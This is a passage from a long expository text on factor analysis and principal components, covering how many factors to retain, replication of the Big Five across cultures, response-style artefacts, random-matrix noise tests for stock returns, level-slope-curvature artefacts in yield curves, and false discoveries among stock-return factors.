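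Better technique could not separate those last two, because only one variable measured cost per pound and a common factor has to affect at least two variables. A real cause that affects only one variable can't be distinguished from that variable's unique variation. Preacher and MacCallum's corrected analysis is convincing on the other dimensions, but they chose four factors partly because four were easier to interpret, and they knew what the blocks were.

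### How many factors to keep

The rule is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, because a component with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single variable does. For the six tests V1 to V6, the first two eigenvalues are about 3.1 and 0.8, so the rule correctly keeps one. But chance correlations can make it keep too many factors. If a researcher measures fifty unrelated variables, small accidental correlations will push nearly half of the eigenvalues above 1. The rule can also keep too few factors, as it did with the blocks.

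Another method is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, in a scree plot, and keep those before the last large drop. After Preacher and MacCallum removed an estimate of each variable's unique variance, the eigenvalues for the reconstructed blocks were 6.85, 1.65, 1.08, 0.52, 0.09 and 0.01, followed by slightly negative values. The last large drop comes after the fourth. Scree plots are often less clear than this one, and two people can read the same plot differently.

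In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which replaces the fixed threshold with a null model. The analyst generates random data with the same number of people and variables, calculates its eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors from the real data whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones.

Suppose 100 pupils take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.05. When three variables all correlate at r, the eigenvalues are 1 + 2r, 1 − r and 1 − r, so here they are 1.10, 0.95 and 0.95. Only the first is above 1, so Swift would keep one factor.

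If the scores were random numbers instead, a chance correlation among 100 pupils would typically be about 0.1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. If all three correlations are 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If all three are −0.1, they are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8. Any mixture of signs gives one of these two sets, and the two are equally common, so the average eigenvalues are 1.15, 1.00 and 0.85.

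| | First | Second | Third | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 | |
| Tests correlating at 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Tests correlating at 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

The analyst stops at the first eigenvalue that falls below its random counterpart, so the third column never comes into play. In practice a computer generates hundreds of random data sets, and many researchers use the 95th percentile instead of the average. (In finance, a formula for the random threshold often takes the place of the simulation.)

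Preacher and MacCallum applied parallel analysis to the blocks and found four factors, as the scree plot did. They also tried the methods on 24 mental tests that 145 Illinois pupils had taken. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.014, so the old rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 gives five factors, while the scree plot and parallel analysis give four.

Parallel analysis can also keep the wrong number of factors. If each variable's unique variance is left in, the third eigenvalue for the blocks is 1.10, while random data of that size average about 1.3, so this version would keep only two factors. The first factor accounts for so much of the variance that later eigenvalues may not exceed those from random data. With very large samples, the method can keep too many factors. For 50 questions and several hundred thousand respondents, random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so almost any small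 quirk that a few questions share will count as a factor.

### Comparing factors from different studies

A factor that exceeds chance in one sample should turn up again in others. To measure how similar two factors are, psychologists use a coefficient of congruence named after Ledyard Tucker, who also reconstructed Armstrong's data:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of variable i in the two studies. Suppose that four questions load 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 on a factor in one country and 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in another. The products of the paired loadings add up to 1.44, and the squared loadings add up to 1.50 in the first country and 1.42 in the second, so φ = 1.44/√(1.50 × 1.42) = 0.99. By convention, a φ between 0.85 and 0.94 means fair similarity, and researchers treat the two factors as the same if φ is 0.95 or higher.

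The lower threshold is easy to reach when most loadings are positive. In the earlier example with three verbal and three number tests, the verbal factor V loaded 0.80 on the verbal tests and 0.20 on the number tests, while the general factor G loaded 0.71 on all six. Their congruence is 0.86, which would count as fair agreement by this standard, even though V is a factor of Thurstone's kind and G is one of Spearman's.

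The same formula gives the cosine similarity between two latents of a sparse autoencoder. A given value is stronger evidence that two latents are related, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero.

### The Big Five in other languages

The Big Five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Psychologists first found them with the lexical approach. They collected a language's words for describing people, asked people to rate themselves or others on those words, and factor analyzed the ratings. Later researchers wrote questionnaires of statements, such as "I am the life of the party". According to *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, the factors from these two traditions are more alike than different.

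The questionnaires replicate well in many places. *Personalizing Mobile Apps for Health Behavioral Change According to Personality* summarizes work on one of the longest, in which the five factors emerged from German, Portuguese, Hebrew, Chinese, Korean and Japanese translations. Another study replicated the American structure in 50 cultures, though most participants were students. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) analyzes a 50-statement questionnaire in which every statement loaded fairly strongly on the factor it was meant to measure, though some also loaded quite strongly on another factor.

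This is much more evidence than most proposed factors get, but translated questionnaires make replication easier because their statements were selected to fit five factors. Thurstone made the same complaint about tests for g. Researchers also often rotate the factors from a new country towards the American pattern before they calculate the congruence. A harder test is to start from the personality words of another language. In such studies, the neuroticism and openness factors vary more.

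The wording of the questionnaire statements may account for part of the agreement. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, used a language model to measure how similar the 50 statements of a Big Five questionnaire are in meaning. They factor analyzed these similarities, without using anyone's answers, and compared the resulting factors with those from the answers of 874,434 respondents. The congruence was 0.92 for openness but only 0.52 for agreeableness, and two of the factors from the wording mixed extraversion with agreeableness.

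One can predict some of the factor structure from the questionnaire's wording before anyone answers it. If people simply give similar answers to similar sentences, a factor will recur in every language into which the questionnaire is translated well. Yanitski and Westbury take a more favorable view, that the meanings of the statements partly define a trait. Answers also contain information that wording lacks. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in the answers but not in the wording, presumably because the same people tend to have both.

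### The Tsimane

The Tsimane are forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon, and many of them cannot read. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues describe giving 632 of them a translated 44-statement Big Five questionnaire. They did not find robust support for the five factors. Statements meant to measure the same factor did not correlate well, and the factors did not match the American ones even after rotation towards them.

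They found two main factors instead, which *Personality traits across countries* lists as prosociality and industriousness. Industriousness included being efficient, persevering and thorough, as conscientiousness does, but also energetic, relaxed and helpful. Gurven suggested in a statement published by PsyPost that people in small societies have fewer social and economic niches to choose from, and may need abilities that combine several of the usual traits.

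The Tsimane may really differ, or the questionnaire may not have worked. A much larger study makes the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2013. In *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019) examined 29 face-to-face surveys with 94,751 respondents in 23 low- and middle-income countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The questions generally failed to measure the intended traits, but they worked much better in internet surveys. Internet respondents choose to take part and are probably better educated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the interview. It does show that the five factors can be missing from some people's answers even when they appear in the answers of others in the same country.

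Gurven and colleagues considered poor schooling as an explanation, but the five-factor model fit no better among Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had attended school. They also asked another group to rate their spouses, and the five factors did not emerge from those ratings either. These checks are good evidence against a simple effect of education, but they all relied on the same questionnaire.

### How answering habits can create a factor

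Connecticut Public (2019) reported that people in the face-to-face surveys gave contradictory answers to questions about the same thing. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Acquiescence alone can produce a factor.

Suppose six statements concern six unrelated traits, and the tendency to agree accounts for 20% of the variance in each answer. Every pair of statements then correlates at 0.20. A single factor fits perfectly, with loadings of √0.20 ≈ 0.45 and an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.20 = 2.0. In a sample of a few hundred people, that is far above what random answers would give, so the factor would pass parallel analysis. It would also replicate, because a second sample with the same tendency would show nearly the same loadings, with a congruence close to 1. An analyst who read the six statements could probably think of a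 name for the factor, even though the traits are unrelated.

Questionnaire writers try to guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content, by including reversed statements. A talkative person should agree with "I talk a lot" and disagree with "I am quiet", so someone who agrees with both is showing acquiescence. But reversed statements can make one trait look like two factors. Suppose a questionnaire has four statements about talkativeness, two in each direction, and the trait accounts for 30% of the variance in each answer and acquiescence for 20%. Two statements in the same direction correlate at 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Two in opposite directions correlate at −0.30 + 0.20 = −0.10, which becomes 0.10 once the analyst flips the scores of the reversed pair. The eigenvalues are 1.7, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and having two above 1 suggests two factors. Without acquiescence,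 the second eigenvalue would have been 0.7.

If a questionnaire has enough pairs of opposed statements, a researcher can estimate each person's tendency to agree, called acquiescence, and subtract it. Buehler, Sharma and Stein corrected for acquiescence in surveys of rural households in Thailand and Vietnam and found five factors that largely matched the Big Five. The structure can therefore appear in low-income rural samples. Among the Tsimane, however, leaving out the reversed statements produced factors resembling extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the overall fit to the five-factor model stayed poor.

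### Tests that go beyond replication

Psychologists ask for evidence beyond replication, because a habit of answering can replicate too. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a trait such as conscientiousness is defined by its place in a "nomological network", meaning its lawful relations to behavior and to other traits, rather than by any single measurement. Conscientious people should miss fewer deadlines, for instance, but need not go to more parties. The more of these expectations hold, the stronger the measure's construct validity, which is the case that it measures the intended trait.

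The Big Five do well by this standard, since they are associated with many outcomes in people's lives. But the standard is only demanding if researchers state beforehand which correlations they expect, because almost any broad factor will correlate with something. Answering habits also remain a problem when the outcome comes from another questionnaire, because a tendency to agree with statements can produce the correlation.

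Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design in 1959 that deals with this directly. The researcher measures several traits by several different methods and compares all the correlations. Suppose that people rate themselves on extraversion (E) and conscientiousness (C), and their spouses rate them too:

| | E, self | C, self | E, spouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, self | 0.40 | | |
| E, spouse | 0.50 | 0.05 | |
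| C, spouse | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Ratings of extraversion by two different people correlate at 0.50, as do ratings of conscientiousness, which supports both traits. The two traits also correlate with each other at 0.40 when the same person rates both, but at only 0.05 when different people do. Most of the 0.40 must therefore come from how each person fills in the form. Someone who ran a factor analysis on the self-ratings alone would have mistaken it for something about personality.

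Comparing a trait across methods only works if the methods are really different. R Documentation's *Multi-Trait Multi-Method correlation matrix reported by Jackson and Singer (1967)* describes a study with four traits and five kinds of judgment, such as how desirable a trait is in oneself and how harmful it is. That gives 20 scores and 190 correlations, of which 40 compare the same trait across two kinds of judgment. But the same 480 people made all five judgments, so the same habits could have affected all five. Spouses' ratings are more independent, although spouses also talk to each other.

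Comparisons between countries raise a different problem, because the same answer can mean different things in different places. To test for this, researchers add a constant ν (nu) to the factor model, which is the average answer to each question from people who score zero on the factors:

x = ν + Λξ + ε

Researchers then check for measurement invariance in stages. If the same questions go with the same factors in every country, the questionnaire has configural invariance. If the loadings Λ are also equal, it has metric invariance, and a one-point difference on the factor has the same effect on answers everywhere. Scalar invariance requires the constants ν to be equal too. Suppose people in one country are more reluctant to call themselves hardworking, however hard they work. Their ν for that statement is lower, and a comparison of averages would understate their conscientiousness.

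*The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study of large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries. A short Big Five questionnaire had good configural and acceptable metric invariance in all of them, but not full scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore compare how the traits relate to other things in those countries with some confidence, but they can't safely rank the countries by average extraversion. The questionnaire was also less reliable where educational achievement was lower. A factor that reflected only acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, could pass the invariance tests too if that tendency were equally common everywhere.

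### Five, six or fewer

By these standards, the Big Five reproducibly describe how educated people answer personality questionnaires. They are unlikely to be only habits of answering, because raters agree with one another and the factors are linked to life outcomes. The number five is less certain. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* notes that even with parallel analysis there is no strict rule for choosing the number of factors, and that intuition and experience still play a large part.

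The main alternative to the Big Five is HEXACO, which Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed from lexical studies in several languages. It adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility, which separates sincere and modest people from sly and greedy ones. It also assigns some traits to different factors. A quick temper, for example, counts as low agreeableness in HEXACO but mostly as neuroticism in the Big Five.

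A questionnaire with few statements about honesty could not have revealed a separate honesty factor, just as Swift's single price variable could not reveal cost per pound. So the many replications of five factors with Big Five questionnaires are weak evidence against a sixth. Defenders of the Big Five can reply that agreeableness already covers much of honesty and modesty, which makes the disagreement partly about rotation and how finely to divide the same traits.

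Other researchers prefer fewer factors. Some studies have replicated only three across languages, and van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, returned to the Tsimane and argued for a single general factor, which they interpreted as social effectiveness. Self-ratings and spouse ratings of this factor overlapped, and it correlated with ratings of social engagement. Gurven and von Rueden co-wrote both this paper and the one that had found two factors. The two results are compatible if the general factor sits above the other two, as g sits above Thurstone's abilities, but then it is hard to say which level is real.

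Researchers also disagree about whether the factors are causes. In one influential theory, each factor reflects an inborn tendency that shapes a person's habits and answers. *If Gordon Allport was right* defends the psychologist's older objection that such factors are abstractions that describe an average person and may fit no individual. In remarks published by Medical Xpress (2013), Gurven said there was "no good theory" of why the Big Five take the form they do.

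Interventions of the kind that could test g are difficult with people but fairly easy with language models. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used fine-tuning to change 24 traits in language models, one at a time. They predicted the side effects from the correlations between similar traits in humans. These predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.32 with the observed effects. For example, training a model to be more cooperative made it less agreeable, although the two traits are positively correlated in people.

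## Principal components of stock returns and interest rates

Finance researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to extract hidden factors. They have far more data than psychologists, and markets produce more every day, so they can check whether a component found in one year persists in the next. In stocks, a simple noise test picks out components that turned out to match the whole market and particular industries. Three components of interest rates look just as convincing and appear in almost every data set, but they would appear even if no such factors were driving the rates.

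### How large an eigenvalue noise can produce

Take N stocks and record the return of each, meaning the relative change in its price, on T dates. If the stocks were unrelated and the record were infinitely long, every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be 1. In a shorter record, chance correlations push some eigenvalues up and others down. In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far. When N and T are both large, and T is at least as large as N, the eigenvalues of pure noise lie between

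λ_min = (1 − √(N/T))² and λ_max = (1 + √(N/T))²

For N = 100 stocks and T = 400 days, √(N/T) is 0.5, so noise alone gives eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25. The rule of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 would retain dozens of meaningless ones. With 1,600 days, the upper end of that range falls to 1.56.

The formula does the same job as parallel analysis in psychology, but without simulated data. It assumes that returns on different dates are independent. With finite data, noise alone can produce an eigenvalue slightly above the edge, so such an eigenvalue is weak evidence of a real factor.

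### Stock components above the edge

Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues applied this test in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* to 406 stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over 1,309 days between 1991 and 1996. The noise edge for that many stocks and days is 2.42. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times the noise edge, and its component weighted every stock roughly equally, so they interpreted the component as the whole market.

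A component that large also lowers the edge for the others, because the eigenvalues must add up to N and the market component leaves less variance for noise. Laloux and colleagues subtracted the market's share, which left 85% of the variance and lowered the edge to about 2.1. They then let the noise level vary and got the best fit at 74%, with an edge of about 1.8. The noise formula described 94% of the eigenvalues well, and the other 6%, or about 24 components, lay above the edge. The 6% is rough because they fitted the noise level to the same data, but the market component would stand out at any plausible noise level.

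In *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series*, Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (1999) found much the same in the 1,000 largest American stocks, using 30-minute returns from 1994 and 1995. Their edge was 1.94 and their largest eigenvalue about 50. To see how many companies mattered in each component, they summed the fourth powers of its weights and took the reciprocal, which gives n when n stocks have equal weights and the rest have none. Several components above the edge seemed to involve groups of about 50 companies, but the researchers did not say what those companies had in common.

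Researchers named the components later. In *Identifying Business Sectors from Stock Price Fluctuations*, Gopikrishnan, Rosenow and colleagues first removed the market's influence from every stock, because it obscured the smaller components. They then added up each component's squared weights by industry. Most components had a clear peak, for example in oil refining, car making, drugs or paper. Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2001) analysed the same data at greater length in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data*, and reported that the market component had a correlation of 0.85 with the S&P 500 index.

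Some of the components did not fit the industry labels at first. Two of them each mixed gold-mining companies with banks. When Gopikrishnan and colleagues took the sum and difference of these two components, the gold miners and the banks separated. This is the rotation problem again, in which small amounts of noise can mix components that have nearly the same variance. Another component combined telecommunications, metal mining and banking, and its companies turned out to do a lot of business in Latin America. Someone scoring the components only by industry would have rated this one poorly, even though it had a good explanation.

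The larger components were also more stable over time. The market components from the first and second halves of 1994 had a cosine similarity of 0.93, ignoring sign. Plerou and colleagues found that the two largest components were stable for as long as 20 years in daily data on 422 stocks going back to 1962. Components closer to the noise edge were less stable, as one would expect if noise affects them more.

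Gopikrishnan and colleagues also used the components to choose portfolios, since an investor who wants a given return at the lowest risk needs to know which stocks move together. They chose portfolios using the correlations from 1994 and compared the predicted risk with the actual risk in 1995. The actual risk, measured as variance, was about 170% higher than predicted, but about 25% higher when they kept only the components above the edge. The search for a low-risk portfolio favors combinations of stocks that offset one another in the past, often by chance. This test is better evidence than the industry names because it uses new data and doesn't require interpreting the components.

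### What the noise test leaves open

An eigenvalue far above the edge rules out chance as the source of the correlations, but it does not show that they have a single cause. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Collective Origin of the Coexistence of Apparent RMT Noise and Factors*, consider N stocks that all correlate with one another at ρ. The largest eigenvalue is then

λ₁ = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

With 406 stocks and a correlation of 0.14, this gives about 58, close to the value in Laloux and colleagues' data. Even a correlation of 0.01 would give about 5, twice the noise edge. The component has nearly equal weights whatever makes the stocks correlate, so finding it in another decade adds little evidence about the cause. Malevergne and Sornette call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since one can describe either the factor or the correlations as the cause of the other.

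Companies also trade with one another and compete for the same customers. Gopikrishnan and colleagues proposed a model in which such interactions produce the correlations, much as in the mutualism model of mental abilities. But news about interest rates affects most companies at once, which could also produce correlations. PCA of returns cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Components below the edge can still reflect real correlations. Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka, in *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise*, studied 100 large American stocks and found that more eigenvalues fell outside the noise range when they used longer records. Later work in random-matrix theory explains why. A component separates from the noise only if its true eigenvalue is above 1 + √(N/T), which is 1.5 for N = 100 stocks and T = 400 days. Suppose five of those stocks have a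 correlation of 0.10 with one another and none with the other stocks. Their component has a true eigenvalue of 1.4, so the test would miss it. With 1,600 days, the threshold falls to 1.25 and the component would show up.

### Level, slope and curvature

A government borrows for different lengths of time, or maturities, and each maturity has its own interest rate, called a yield. The yields plotted against maturity form the yield curve. In 1991 Robert Litterman and José Scheinkman described three components of its movements that economists have used ever since. In the first, called level, all yields move in the same direction. In the second, called slope, short and long yields move in opposite directions. In the third, called curvature, the middle of the curve moves in the opposite direction to both ends.

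*Level-Slope-Curvature* (Lord and Pelsser, 2005) reports that many studies have found that three components account for 95% to 99% of the variation in interest rates, and that the same is true of the prices of copper for delivery at different future dates. Lord and Pelsser asked whether the three components, which are naturally read as forces acting on interest rates, might be an artefact of PCA.

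An extreme case shows how that could happen. A forward rate is the interest rate, fixed today, for borrowing during a particular future year, and a bond's yield is roughly the average of the forward rates for the years until it matures. Suppose the forward rates for each of the next 16 years change independently and by similar amounts. Then nothing moves the curve as a whole or tilts it.

The yields still correlate, because their averages overlap. If each forward rate has variance σ², an n-year yield has variance σ²/n. Its covariance with a longer, m-year yield is σ²/m, so the correlation is

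r = (σ²/m) / √(σ²/n × σ²/m) = √(n/m)

For bonds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, the correlations are:

| | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 years | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 years | | | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 8 years | | | | 0.71 |

PCA of this matrix gives these weights for the first three components:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
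| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| 4 years | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.61 |
| 8 years | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| 16 years | 0.40 | −0.58 | 0.54 |
| Eigenvalue | 3.14 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Share of variance | 63% | 20% | 8% |

The first three components are level, slope and curvature. They account for 91% of the variance, although the data contain 16 independent causes, none of which acts on the whole curve. All the correlations are positive, so the first component's weights all have the same sign. The second component must be at right angles to the first, so it has both positive and negative weights. It captures the most variance if neighbouring maturities, which are highly correlated, have similar weights, so the sign changes only once. The third must be at right angles to both, and the smoothest weights that satisfy this change sign twice.

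A noise test would not reject these components. With 400 months of data, the noise edge for five series is about 1.24, far below the first eigenvalue. If the edge is lowered after each component, as Laloux and colleagues did for the market, it is about 0.46 for the second component and 0.21 for the third, and both eigenvalues are well above their edges. The formula is only approximate for so few series, but the components are not noise. They would also recur in any country whose forward rates behaved the same way.

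Another researcher had found this pattern in a numerical example with independent forward rates, and Lord and Pelsser proved that it always occurs. They also cite a proof that the components approach a flat line, half a cosine wave and a full cosine wave when neighbours correlate very highly and correlations shrink by a constant factor with each step of distance. Maxwell Shinn's smooth signals produced waves for the same reason.

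However, smoothness does not guarantee all three shapes. Lord and Pelsser generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for each of several sizes. As in real yield data, the correlations fell with the distance between maturities and were higher between neighbouring long maturities than between neighbouring short ones. Every matrix had a slope component, but curvature was missing from 18% of those with four maturities and 35% of those with five. Curvature is therefore slightly more informative about the data than slope, which appears almost automatically.

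### Smoothing and overlap in real interest rates

Real forward rates are not independent, so the example does not show that the usual components are wholly artificial. But part of the pattern depends on how researchers prepare the data. Bonds do not exist for every maturity, so researchers usually fit a smooth curve through the available prices. Lord and Pelsser used curves that the German central bank had fitted with a formula, and found level, slope and curvature in both yields and forward rates. In the earlier study, Ilias Lekkos used a method that leaves the curve rougher. Slope and curvature did not appear in those forward rates, and explaining 95% of the variation took up to five components. Lord and Pelsser suspected that the fitting method explained most of the difference.

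In *On the Factor Structure of Bond Returns*, Crump and Gospodinov (2022) similarly argue that the familiar shapes in bond returns reflect correlations between neighbouring maturities, and that the usual measures of fit point to far fewer factors than there really are. The *Supplement to “On the Factor Structure of Bond Returns”* uses the prices of Treasury securities that each make a single payment, rather than fitted curves. It compares the returns on whole bonds with "difference returns", each the extra return from holding a bond that matures one quarter later. A long bond's return, measured relative to a short-term investment, is the sum of many difference returns, and two long bonds share most of those terms.

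The first component explained 97.8% of the variation in the bond returns but only 51.7% of the variation in the difference returns, where it took ten components to explain 90%. Both sets of returns come from the same prices, but summing alone can concentrate most of the variance in a few components. If 20 difference returns were independent and equally variable, the first component of their running sums would explain 81% of the variance, and the first three would explain 93%.

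The 51.7% still suggests a substantial common influence, since the first component of 20 independent and equally variable series would explain only about 5% of the variance in a long record. So the level component probably reflects something real as well as the overlap. Lord and Pelsser call the three components "part fact, and part artefact" in the 2007 version of their paper, as quoted in Clarus' *Principal Component Analysis of the Swap Curve*. They count the order of the maturities and their positive correlations as fact, and the right angles that PCA imposes and the smoothing of the data as artefact.

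Geneticists had a similar dispute over principal components of genetic variation in Europe. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the components, saw gradients across the continent, and read them as traces of ancient migrations. As *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that similar gradients arise without any large migration when people tend to have children with others who live nearby. In later simulations of farmers spreading across Europe, the gradient often ran at right angles to the migration. The gradients are therefore weak evidence for the ancient migrations, though those may well have happened.

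For smooth data, the null model has to be smooth too, because almost any smooth pattern looks significant when compared with unordered random numbers. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, corrected for the similarity between neighbouring places by including it in their model. Crump and Gospodinov (2025), in *Deconstructing the Yield Curve*, break the yield curve into pieces that depend only weakly on one another and resample those, which avoids assuming any particular number of factors. Repeating the analysis on differences between neighbours, as Crump and Gospodinov did with the bonds, also helps, because a component that disappears there owed much of its strength to overlap.

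### Factors that a model learns from returns

Ordinary PCA gives each stock a fixed weight on each component, but companies change. A small, fast-growing company may be large and stable ten years later. In 2019 Bryan Kelly, Seth Pruitt and Yinan Su introduced instrumented principal component analysis, in which the loadings depend on what is known about a company at the time:

r_{i,t+1} = β_{i,t}ᵀ f_{t+1} + ε_{i,t+1}, with β_{i,t} = Γᵀ z_{i,t}

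Here r is stock i's return in the coming month minus the return on a safe investment. The list z contains the company's characteristics, such as its size and recent returns, and the table Γ (gamma) converts them into loadings β on a few factors f. The method estimates Γ and the factors together from past returns. With 36 characteristics and five factors, Γ has 180 entries, whereas fixed loadings would require estimating five numbers for each of several thousand stocks.

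Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2021) replaced Γ with a neural network, so that a characteristic can matter more for some companies than for others. Their model is an autoencoder because it combines the returns of many stocks into a few factors, then uses the loadings to turn these factors back into a return for each stock. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few hidden units and computes its loadings with a neural network.

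Nobody has to name these factors. Researchers judge them mainly by how well they fit returns from later years, using two measures:

total R² = 1 − Σ(r − βᵀf)² / Σr²

predictive R² = 1 − Σ(r − βᵀλ)² / Σr²

The sums run over all stocks and months in the test period. In the first formula, f is the factors' actual return in the test month. In the second, λ (lambda) is their average return in earlier months, which an investor could have known beforehand. Total R² therefore measures whether stocks with similar loadings still move together, while predictive R² measures whether the loadings forecast which stocks will earn more. For monthly returns on single stocks, predictive R² is usually below 1%, because most price changes are unpredictable.

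Gu and colleagues trained their model on returns from 1957 to 1974, chose its settings using returns from 1975 to 1986, and tested it on returns from 1987 to 2016, retraining it each year on the data available by then. Its pricing errors (the average returns its loadings did not explain) were much smaller than those of other leading factor models. A result that held over 30 years of new returns is unlikely to be due to chance.

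Out-of-sample fit would not have exposed the artefact in interest rates, though. If the 16 forward rates kept moving independently, level, slope and curvature would also explain about 91% of next year's variance. Such an artefact is less likely to produce a high predictive R², which also requires the loadings to line up with average returns. Rotating the factors leaves the predictions unchanged, so a good score on either measure supports the set of factors as a whole but not the identity of any single factor.

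The test years were not fully out of sample either. Gu and colleagues used 94 characteristics from earlier research, many of them published because they had predicted returns during part of the test period.

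## The hundreds of proposed stock-return factors

The 94 characteristics that Gu and colleagues used in their model came from a large literature. Since the 1960s, finance researchers have proposed hundreds of factors that seem to predict which stocks will earn more than others. Unlike principal components, these factors had names from the start, and many came with an explanation. Most are old enough for us to see whether they kept predicting returns.

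### From a characteristic to a factor

One well-known factor is based on the ratio of a company's book value (its assets minus its debts, according to its accounts) to its stock market value. Each June, a researcher ranks all stocks by this ratio. The factor's return in each of the next twelve months is the return on the top tenth minus the return on the bottom tenth. This is the return from buying the top tenth and selling the bottom tenth short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls.

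This return is a proxy for a possible source of risk that nobody observes directly. If companies with high ratios share that risk, the difference between the two groups' returns should rise and fall with it.

A factor earns a premium if its true average return is above zero. Researchers test this with the t-statistic:

t = average return / (standard deviation / √T)

where T is the number of months. An average of 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 4% over 400 months gives t = 0.5 / (4/20) = 2.5. If the true average is zero, t falls outside ±1.96 in only about 5% of samples, so 1.96 is the usual threshold.

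Economists explain premiums in two main ways. Investors may demand extra return for holding stocks that do badly in bad times, and such a premium should last even when everyone knows about it. Or investors may misjudge certain companies, in which case the premium should shrink once traders notice the mistake. Stocks can also move together, as those of oil companies do, without earning a premium.

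### How many factors would pass by chance

In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu catalogued 316 factors from 313 papers. If none of them were related to returns, about 16 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Nearly all the published factors did pass, but researchers rarely publish failures. If they had tested 6,320 factors unrelated to returns and published only those that passed, the journals would also contain about 316.

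The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 316 tests, a factor passes only if the probability that a factor with no real effect would do at least as well is below 0.016%, which requires a t-statistic of 3.78. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it also rejects many real factors.

A milder method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the factors that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, a p-value being the probability that an empty factor would do at least as well. It then compares the p-value in position b with

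b × 5% / (M × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M

and M is the number of tests. Every factor passes up to the last position where the p-value is within its limit. Harvey and colleagues give an example with ten tests, all of which pass at 1.96. Here c is 2.93. The sixth p-value is 0.85%, below its limit of 1.02%, but the seventh is 1.28%, above its limit of 1.19%, and the rest are also too high. Six factors therefore pass, compared with three under Bonferroni's rule.

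Harvey and colleagues also estimated that 71% of the factors researchers had tried were missing from their list, and they recalculated the thresholds to allow for this:

| Method | Factors passing in the ten-test example | Threshold for t, published factors only | Threshold for t, with missing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3 | 3.78 | 4.01 |
| Limit on the share of false discoveries | 6 | 2.78 | 3.18 |

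Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) recommended that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0, and argued that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2017) reports that Harvey, Liu and Zhu's methods classed between 80 and 158 of 296 significant factors as false discoveries, or 27% to 53%, so only the strictest method supports the word "most".

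Even those figures may be too high. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, argue that a factor can miss a strict threshold and still be real. They simulated factors from Harvey and colleagues' estimates and found that only 8.8% of those above the old threshold of 1.96 were false. Of the simulated factors that passed 1.96 but not 3.0, 81% were real. The paper *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) takes the same position.

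Chen and Zimmermann's best argument that chance alone doesn't explain the published factors is the size of the t-statistics. Of the 207 factors they rebuilt, 74 had t-statistics above 4. A factor with no real effect would do that about once in 16,000 tries, so researchers would have needed more than a million tries to find 74 by chance. This makes it very unlikely that the whole literature is noise, but it helps little in judging a single factor with a t-statistic of 2.2, which could easily be luck.

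### Decay from chance and decay from traders

The obvious way to check a factor is to test it on new data. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) did this for 97 published factors. Compared with the original studies, returns were 26% lower between the end of each study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

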